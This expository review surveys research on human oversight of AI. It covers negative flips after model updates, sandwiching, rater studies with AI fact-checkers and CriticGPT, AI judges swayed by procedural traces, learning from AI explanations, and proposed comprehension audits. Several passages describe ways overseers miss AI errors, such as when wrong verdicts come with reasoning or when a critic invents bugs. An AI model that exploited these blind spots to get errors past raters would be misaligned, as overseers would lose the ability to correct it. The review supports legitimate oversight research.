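Mozannar and colleagues noted in 2022 that people's understanding of an AI has to change whenever the AI does. A lesson can go out of date quickly. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5's five weak skills in school mathematics would have been too suspicious of GPT-4o on most of them, since only one skill met the same threshold for GPT-4o.

An update can also create errors where there were none. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and the new one on 930, but 30 of the old model's right answers become wrong. The new model is better overall, but people who knew the old model would have no reason to expect 30 of the new model's 70 errors. As the paper's title indicates,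 no single kind of warning sign reliably predicts which answers will flip.

Overseers may not know that a model has been updated. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, and cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that people often keep trusting an AI after an update makes it worse.

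People may be slow to correct an outdated lesson through experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who found out after each one whether an AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change. Some people may have changed their minds too slightly to move the rating, and one result is often weak evidence. Ratings were more likely to change when the result was further from what people expected, so people might notice a new and obvious weakness sooner than a subtle one.

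Developers can test each new version on questions with known answers before overseers rely on an old lesson. If the new version does well on a topic the lesson warns about, they can remove the warning. Finding new weaknesses is harder, because it requires questions on topics where the old version did well.

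## Helping human raters find errors in model output

Overseers who have learned a model's weak spots know where to look for errors, but someone still has to judge each answer. Developers of language models pay people, known as raters, to do this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, and the developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this training may reward answers that only look good.

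*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Many proposed solutions use AI to help the supervisor. For example, one model might point out flaws in another's answer, or two models might argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them.

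### Testing non-experts against experts

These methods are hard to test on a system that outperforms everyone, because nobody can reliably mark the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from experts, who then score the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on both sound research and debunked claims. A method that lets non-experts supervise a model that outperforms them might also work for experts once a model outperforms them too.

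Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant about 100 multiple-choice questions, either exam questions from MMLU or questions about 5,000-word stories they had five minutes to read. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did on their own. But only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help.

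Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations. Participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they sent the assistant more than one message. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

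### Cross-examining a model

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two studies with questions that few participants would know anything about. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was usually right and were not allowed to look anything up.

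Every participant first took a tutorial on questioning the AI. It recommended asking about specific facts, asking whether each option was true or false, and asking the AI to explain its answer. It also recommended restarting the conversation and asking again, because the AI tended to stick to its mistakes. The study can't show whether the tutorial helped, because everyone took it.

Before questioning the AI, half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, and the other half read none.

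| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before questioning the AI | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, no arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

The arguments did not significantly affect how much accuracy improved (p = 0.43). Overall, participants scored 71% after questioning the AI, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of its original answers. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

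Each participant had one such question, so there were 192. They answered 72 of these correctly (38%), which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Cross-examination therefore seems to have overcome about one in five of the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that it might not work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

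### Checking an answer online

In the second study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. The answers and arguments were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's list for it included the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, the only words that differed between the two.

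People with these suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, not a significant difference. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). This gap did not appear among the other 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped.

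Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing GPT-4's answers helped or hurt.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching the questions. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but online sources may also have seemed to support the wrong answers, since questions that mislead GPT-4 could easily mislead a person searching the web. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having a larger group research the same questions without first seeing GPT-4's answers.

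### Evidence with and without a verdict

Google DeepMind tested whether raters do better when they see an AI's evidence without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the accuracy of individual sentences from Gemini's answers. Trained fact-checkers had already judged the 1,918 sentences.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web and selects relevant quotations. It then writes its reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict on the sentence. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a team member describes the arrangement as a kind of sandwich, because the AI checked facts better than the raters but worse than the experts. Working alone, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly and the raters 75.1%.

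The AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of its verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. A developer could therefore accept the AI's verdicts when its confidence is high and have people check the other sentences.

Ten groups of about 72 people each then rated doubtful sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% in the last row is inferred from the other figures.

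| Shown to raters | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results and quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right (p = 0.009) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than with no help (p < 0.001), even though they saw on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading.

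The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the overall benefit of evidence. Only one of the nine kinds of help, evidence, significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with so many comparisons, a result this strong could be due to chance.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of its verdicts that are right, these results give

accuracy with evidence alone = 0.793p + 0.640(1 − p),

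accuracy with everything = 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p).

The two are equal when p is about 0.74. If the AI were right 90% of the time, showing everything would produce higher average accuracy, but people would still miss more of the AI's errors. This estimate is rough because people would probably respond differently to easier sentences, but it shows how a developer who looks only at average accuracy could choose the display that makes errors harder to catch.

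One group saw the AI's full case for each verdict, similar to the opposing arguments in the study by Recchia and colleagues. This group's accuracy was 64.9%, no better than with no help, although wrong verdicts did not mislead them. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the group may have ignored it.

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. The researchers offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, perhaps because checking a path is much easier than checking a fact, which may take a long search and still be inconclusive.

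Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of raters who had evidence decided the rest. The AI alone scored 87.7%, so this is complementary performance. But some raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the gain.

In a later round, raters with more practice scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences without help, slightly more than the earlier group had scored with evidence. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues suggest that future assistants could aim to teach raters as well as help with individual judgments.

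### Critiques of computer code

The fact-checker's output could support or oppose a sentence. Another approach is to train a model only to look for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of Python code produced by ChatGPT. Each critique quotes passages of the code and explains what is wrong with them.

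To train CriticGPT, the researchers needed code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, described each one, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT correctly identified the security risk. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which McAleese and colleagues consider an exaggerated criticism.

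CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

Longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

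predicted quality + k × number of passages criticised.

A higher k favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

In another test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote without help, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT's unedited critiques contained even more of these.

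CriticGPT also examined answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed in 24% of cases that there was a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Other contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critiques may not account for the whole difference, because the answers CriticGPT flagged were more likely to have faults. There was also no answer key to check the reviewers' judgments against.

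McAleese and colleagues had less success with difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. The researchers report that the critics couldn't find the bugs in these programs.

Later researchers have been cautious about these results. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that adding a person did not improve on CriticGPT alone. That is true of the critiques' thoroughness, though people did remove some of the false criticisms. Recchia and colleagues cite 2025 research by Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often failed to show why a subtly incorrect program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one. Models have become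 much better at finding bugs since 2024, so the detection rates from that year are out of date. It is less clear whether people have become better at rejecting invented bugs.

### Long accounts of checking, judged by AI

When there are too many outputs for people to check, a company may have one language model judge another's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such judges respond to a procedural trace, a written account of the steps a model claims to have taken. They analysed 4,551 judgments by five language models. No people judged the same outputs, so the results don't show how a human overseer would respond.

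The judges saw 19 requests for restaurant recommendations, each with several requirements. One asked for the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. With each request, the judges saw customer reviews and a recommendation that either met every requirement or broke exactly one. The recommendation came with no trace, a short summary of the steps, or a detailed account that listed each requirement as checked. The longest version listed one requirement as having been checked twice, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement.

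The judges rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations, whatever the trace claimed. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the share of good recommendations that the judges rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the longest trace. The increase was largest for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 58% to 96%. For two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, the increase was much smaller, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

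Chen and colleagues distinguish a judge's ability to tell good work from bad, called sensitivity, from its readiness to reject work, called its criterion. The long traces made the judges more suspicious, moving the criterion from −0.94 to −1.58, where a more negative number means a judge rejects more readily. The traces changed sensitivity little, from 2.42 to 2.68 on the standard scale.

When the judges rejected good recommendations, about 60% of the reasons they gave were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review removed this complaint and greatly reduced wrongful rejections. Even then, three of the five models rejected more good recommendations as the traces became more detailed, sometimes because no review confirmed that a recommendation met one of the requirements. More detailed traces contain more claims that a judge might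 find unproven.

Whether this suspicion is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that a judge examining 500 good recommendations and 500 bad ones with no trace would miss about 7 bad ones and reject 195 good ones. With a detailed trace, it would miss none but reject 300 good ones. The detailed trace is therefore worth having only if missing an error is at least 15 times as harmful as rejecting a good recommendation. Errors were unusually easy to find in this experiment because a review on the screen always revealed them, so the results don't show whether a convincing account could hide a less obvious error.

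### Critiques compared with justifications

A critique argues that something is wrong with an answer, while a justification argues that the answer is right. In principle, a false critique should do less harm than a false justification. If CriticGPT invents a bug on a particular line, a programmer can check that line and find nothing wrong. But a programmer who believes a model's false claim that its program has no bugs may never look for any.

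The experiments with people give this idea some support. Contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments, and when it reported a serious fault in a "flawless" answer, they usually did not agree. In the fact-checking experiment, people did much worse when the AI gave reasons for a wrong verdict.

False critiques can mislead raters as well as waste their time. Some of the bugs CriticGPT invented remained in its critiques after contractors had edited them. If a rater believes a false criticism and gives a correct answer a low rating, RLHF may train the model to avoid similar correct answers. This mistake is more likely when the criticism is hard to check, such as a claim that a program the rater can't run will fail under unusual conditions.

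The traces in Chen and colleagues' experiment were justifications, some of them false. They mainly led the AI judges to reject good work, the kind of mistake one would expect from a false critique. Contrary to the expected pattern, they did not hide the errors.

DeepMind's fact-checking experiment could provide a more direct comparison, because the AI made both kinds of mistake. Its reasoning was a false critique when it called an accurate sentence inaccurate, and a false justification when it called an inaccurate sentence accurate. Jain and colleagues report the two together as wrong verdicts. Separating them would show whether people resist false critiques more often than false justifications when the source, the task and the amount of text are the same.

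## What people can do after the AI help is removed

An AI that explains its answers might already teach people while helping them with individual judgments, as Jain and colleagues hope future assistants will. If the explanations people read at work also taught them the task, overseers would need less separate training. Testing people afterward without the AI can show whether they have learned it.

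### Advice about food

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) describe three experiments in which people decided which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions about each fact: one to test what they already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned.

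The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, it recommended a meal and gave the fact as its explanation before participants answered. In the second, participants answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the fact and had to work out which meal the fact supported.

The researchers measured improvement as

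(later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score),

so someone who went from 50% to 67% would score 0.34, having removed about a third of their errors. If a score fell, they divided the change by the first score instead. For comparison, the same participants answered other questions without the Meal Assistant and learned only whether they were right.

| Help from the Meal Assistant | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards on comparison questions |
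|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after a first answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs helped people while the AI help was available, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than the comparison questions did. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who see a recommendation can accept it without thinking about the explanation, whereas people who see only the explanation have to use it. They did not compare the designs in a single experiment, and the third experiment also used green arrows to draw more attention to the explanation.

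Making people answer first makes them think about the question, but it did not produce learning. But when people answered first and then read the same fact as feedback on their answer, they improved by 0.354. The researchers suggest that people may pay closer attention to feedback than to optional advice, or take a fact more seriously when it doesn't come from an AI. Participants had read that the Meal Assistant was right "most of the time but not always". That is sensible to tell an overseer, but it may have made the assistant's facts seem less worth remembering.

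People in the building experiment did learn from an AI's answers alone, but they saw several examples of each style, while the Meal Assistant helped with each fact only once. People may therefore learn something from repeated examples that they don't learn from a single recommendation.

The third design avoids the problem by hiding the AI's answer, so it is closer to a short lesson during the task than to a justification. With this design, people who enjoy mental effort improved by 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the rest. Because the Meal Assistant was always right, the experiments don't show what people would have learned from an AI that sometimes gave false facts.

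### Explaining the likely mistake

Hiding the recommendation may be unnecessary if the explanation addresses what the person has misunderstood. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* by having people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character.

One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists every reason for pilates, including that it suits her fitness level and is indoors. A contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

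To write the second kind, the program needs to know what people are likely to choose. The researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on those of ordinary people. Both give each exercise points for how well it meets each of a character's needs, but they weight the needs differently. The program takes the likely human choice from the second model and then uses the expert's weights to calculate, for each need,

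points for the AI's choice − points for the likely human choice.

Suppose pilates scores 3 for flexibility and 1 for muscle, while resistance training scores 0 and 2. The differences are +3 and −1, so the explanation mentions flexibility as an advantage of pilates and muscle as an advantage of resistance training. If both exercises suit someone who likes to be indoors, the difference is zero and the explanation leaves that preference out. GPT-4 then turned the result into sentences.

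The 628 participants first chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, and then for five more without help. The AI was right about ten of the 14. The table shows scores on the last five, adjusted for scores on the first five.

| Help with the 14 characters | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
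| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% |

People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one they were likely to make scored eight percentage points higher than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). That is less than half a question out of five. They also scored higher than people whose explanations used a random exercise as the contrast, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so it is unclear how much predicting people's choices mattered.

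People who saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own read fewer contrasts than people who saw it contrasted with the choice the program guessed they would make, because they got an ordinary explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less free to choose, even though a contrast with their own choice ought to work best, since the program doesn't have to guess what they were thinking.

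The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups, but apparently not from the group without AI. This difference would have raised the AI groups' averages even if nobody had learned anything. It matters less for comparisons between the AI groups.

The AI was wrong about four of the 14 characters, so its explanations for those four supported wrong answers. People still learned from the full set, but there was no comparison group whose AI was always right, so it is unclear how much the wrong explanations reduced their learning.

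Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its suggestion 58% of the time, whether they saw an ordinary explanation or one that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice they were likely to make. They picked the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. The design may have made these errors unusually hard to catch, because the explanation compared the AI's wrong choice with another wrong one. The researchers did not test whether people who had learned more were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes afterwards.

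### Identifying bees and judging news

Other experiments have found no learning. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Participants labelled ten photographs alone, ten with a model's help, and ten more alone. They were in six groups that received different help. One group saw only the model's answer, and another also saw the model's confidence. The other four also saw an explanation, either similar bees from the training data or markings of the visual features that had influenced the answer.

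People were more accurate with the model's help, but showing them explanations with its answers did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing the answers alone. In all six groups, accuracy on the last ten photographs was about the same as on the first ten. The model had low confidence on half of the photographs and mislabelled some of them, so participants had unreliable labels to learn from. Tiredness may also have hidden some learning, but no group labelled all 30 photographs without AI, so the size of that effect is unknown.

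Explanations that showed photographs of similar bees made people more likely to accept the model's mistakes, but didn't teach them to recognise the bees. When the model was wrong, people who saw these photographs agreed with it 63% or 69% of the time, depending on the method used to select the photographs. People who saw only the model's answer agreed 47% of the time.

Those participants finished in a single sitting, and a skill might take longer to develop. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged the items again, and finally judged four new ones alone.

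The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. But when people judged new items without help straight after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001). People became worse at recognising fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

This drop may not mean that the chatbot permanently damaged people's judgment. Scores from the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). If people had permanently lost the skill, they should have done much worse at the start of a session too. Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper drop came partly from short-term dependence or tiredness immediately after using the AI.

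The study had no group that judged news without the chatbot, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could also explain the decline. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary for general readers, says that some people "got worse the more they used AI chatbots". The study does not show this, because everyone attended the same three sessions. It is safer to conclude that people did not learn. The scores from the start of each session are consistent with an improvement of at most two points.

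Many participants thought they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical people who came to feel that the AI was teaching them. One said in the first week that the AI had taught them nothing, and in the last week that it had taught them to compare several credible sources.

Some of the chatbot's conversational strategies may have worked better than others. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the discussion (a correlation of −0.18, which could easily be chance) but better on new fake items afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). With so many strategies compared, a few results like this are likely to appear by chance. Testing whether questions teach more than answers would require an experiment that assigns people to one or the other.

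### Programmers learning from an AI that writes code

Programming is a more practical test because AI now writes much of the code that programmers have to check. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something like a download.

According to a summary published by the AI company Anthropic, the study's main experiment had 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features with it. One version of the task was a normal coding exercise with written instructions, and the other added an AI assistant that could see participants' code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

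Participants who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand (p = 0.01). The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. People without the assistant made more errors while working, including errors about how Trio works, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic suggests that this taught them to debug. People with the assistant avoided most of those errors, so they got less practice fixing them.

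Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
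| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, close to the score of those who coded by hand. Asking for explanations therefore seems to have preserved learning without adding to it. This is uncertain because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the scores may just reflect better programmers asking better questions.

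Shen and Tamkin connect these results to oversight because people who supervise AI-written code need the skills that the assistant seemed to weaken. A supervisor has to read the code, understand the library well enough to judge whether the approach is sound, and work out why something fails. The quiz gave more weight to these skills than to writing code. Junior programmers who let an AI do their work while they are still learning may later be unable to check its work.

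The experiment tested only the first part of this argument. Participants took the quiz soon after the task, so the results do not show whether the gap would last. Participants also did not review AI-written code with planted errors, which would have tested directly whether the people who learned less also caught fewer errors.

### Answers, hints and guided correction

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a similar comparison, in school mathematics, between getting an answer and working towards one. In this randomised experiment, which Bastani and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, high-school students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than students without one. Students whose GPT-4 tutor gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but they learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

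One problem with such tutors is that they wait for students to ask for help. In a two-year trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Asher and colleagues therefore built a tutor that stepped in after every attempt and guided people to correct their own errors.

The study's participants were 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a fencing problem. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, with a 10-foot gap for a gate in one side of length x. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out the whole side that contained the gate. The AI tutor, which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, first asked for the perimeter without a gate. It then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected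 the equation.

Some of the other participants saw only the correct equation after each attempt, and others saw the equation with a standard explanation. A fourth group also received an AI-written explanation of their particular mistake. Everyone practised on three problems and then took a test without help.

People who worked with the tutor corrected 131 of their 206 errors during practice. On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored nine percentage points higher than the two groups that read explanations (p = 0.048). The researchers had predicted no benefit. The groups did not differ significantly on a question about a fence with a missing side or on a harder question that combined several ideas.

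The tutor's sessions lasted 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about seven for the others, so its advantage may have come partly from extra practice. People still found the tutor's sessions less frustrating than reading explanations.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly better test scores than the correct equation alone, although people rated explanations as more helpful. As in the building experiment, people could probably learn a lot by comparing their own attempt with the right answer.

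Asher and colleagues gave the tutor the correct equation, which overseers often don't have. A tutor can steer someone towards the right answer only if it has that answer, and during real oversight the person is supposed to check the AI's answer. Guided correction is therefore easier to use in training, on cases that experts have already solved, than on live decisions.

### A proposal to test researchers' understanding

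If people don't reliably learn from AI while using it, an organisation can't assume that its staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing staff's understanding in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They note reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and cite Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that relying on AI can weaken understanding.

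In public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, regular contributors submitted far more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and 46% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are reading less carefully, but comments are only a rough sign of understanding, because someone can understand a change and have nothing to say about it.

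In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor would choose and study a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. At short notice, the auditor would then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. They would have to explain the design, how the code behaves, why they made important decisions, and what the results showed. They could use AI to find and display files but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

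No one person would need to know everything, but at least one person would have to answer adequately about each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands. The auditor would look for understanding that people had when they approved the work, not what they learned while preparing for the meeting.

The team could pass, pass with conditions or fail. A failure would pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases. Teams could appeal to a review board. Results would not count against individuals in performance reviews.

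An auditor could not examine everything, so some of the choices would be random. If a fraction f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. These figures assume that an auditor recognises every case of poor understanding.

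Bodkin and colleagues say the audits could fail if teams cram beforehand, if auditors who depend on a company for income are lenient, or if competing companies weaken the standards. The proposal includes short notice, independent auditors and outside supervision to prevent these problems. It would be hardest to enforce against a company that chose its own auditors and could end the arrangement.

No company has tried a comprehension audit, and the researchers describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, in which two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes. They want the two grades to agree at least 90% of the time. A failure during the pilot would not oblige the company to pause anything.

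The pilot would show whether the audits are practical and the grading consistent. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the problems. Even if the grades were consistent, teams that pass might not be better at catching an AI's mistakes. A company could test this by planting errors in AI-written research and checking whether teams that do better in the audit find more of them.

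## How far one faulty explanation spreads in each use

People who learn a false lesson from an AI can carry it into many later decisions, while a false reason shown beside a single answer may mislead them only about that answer. A mistake in a lesson therefore seems more dangerous, but it is easier to find before anyone relies on it.

### A thousand cases

An overseer has to judge 1,000 cases, and one explanation in ten is faulty, meaning it gives a false reason. In the first version of the example, the AI explains each case separately, and a fault in one explanation doesn't make a fault in another more likely. About 100 explanations are faulty. The overseer spots 15% of these, roughly the rate at which learners reported a statistics chatbot's errors, and decides the other 85 cases without noticing that the reason given is false.

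The exact number depends on luck. Each case has a 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 chance of having a fault that the overseer misses, so the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.085 × 0.915) ≈ 9.

The number will almost always be between 60 and 110.

Now suppose that the AI instead teaches the overseer ten rules before the work begins, and that each rule governs 100 cases. One rule in ten is faulty, and the overseer follows them all. On average one of the ten rules is faulty, so the expected number of cases decided under a faulty reason is 100. But the faults arrive in blocks of 100, which makes the standard deviation

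100 × √(10 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 95.

There is a 35% chance that all ten rules are sound, and a 26% chance that at least two are faulty, affecting 200 or more cases in total. Without any checking, the lesson is slightly worse on average than explanations of single decisions, and far less predictable. The averages differ only because the overseer in the example notices some faulty explanations but no faulty rules.

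### Testing the rules in advance

A trainer could vet each rule on 20 labelled cases, which are cases with known answers, and keep it if it is right on at least 14. Suppose that a faulty rule is no better than a coin flip, and that a good rule is right 80% of the time. There are 1,048,576 equally likely ways for 20 coin flips to fall, and 60,460 of them have at least 14 heads, so a faulty rule passes about 5.8% of the time. For a rule that is right with probability q, the chance of passing is

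Σ<sub>k=14</sub><sup>20</sup> C(20, k) × q<sup>k</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>20−k</sup>,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 20. When q is 0.8, this comes to about 91%.

Each of the ten rules now has a 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.0058 chance of being faulty and passing the test. The expected number of cases decided under a faulty rule is 10 × 0.0058 × 100, or about 6, and the standard deviation is 100 × √(10 × 0.0058 × 0.9942), or about 24.

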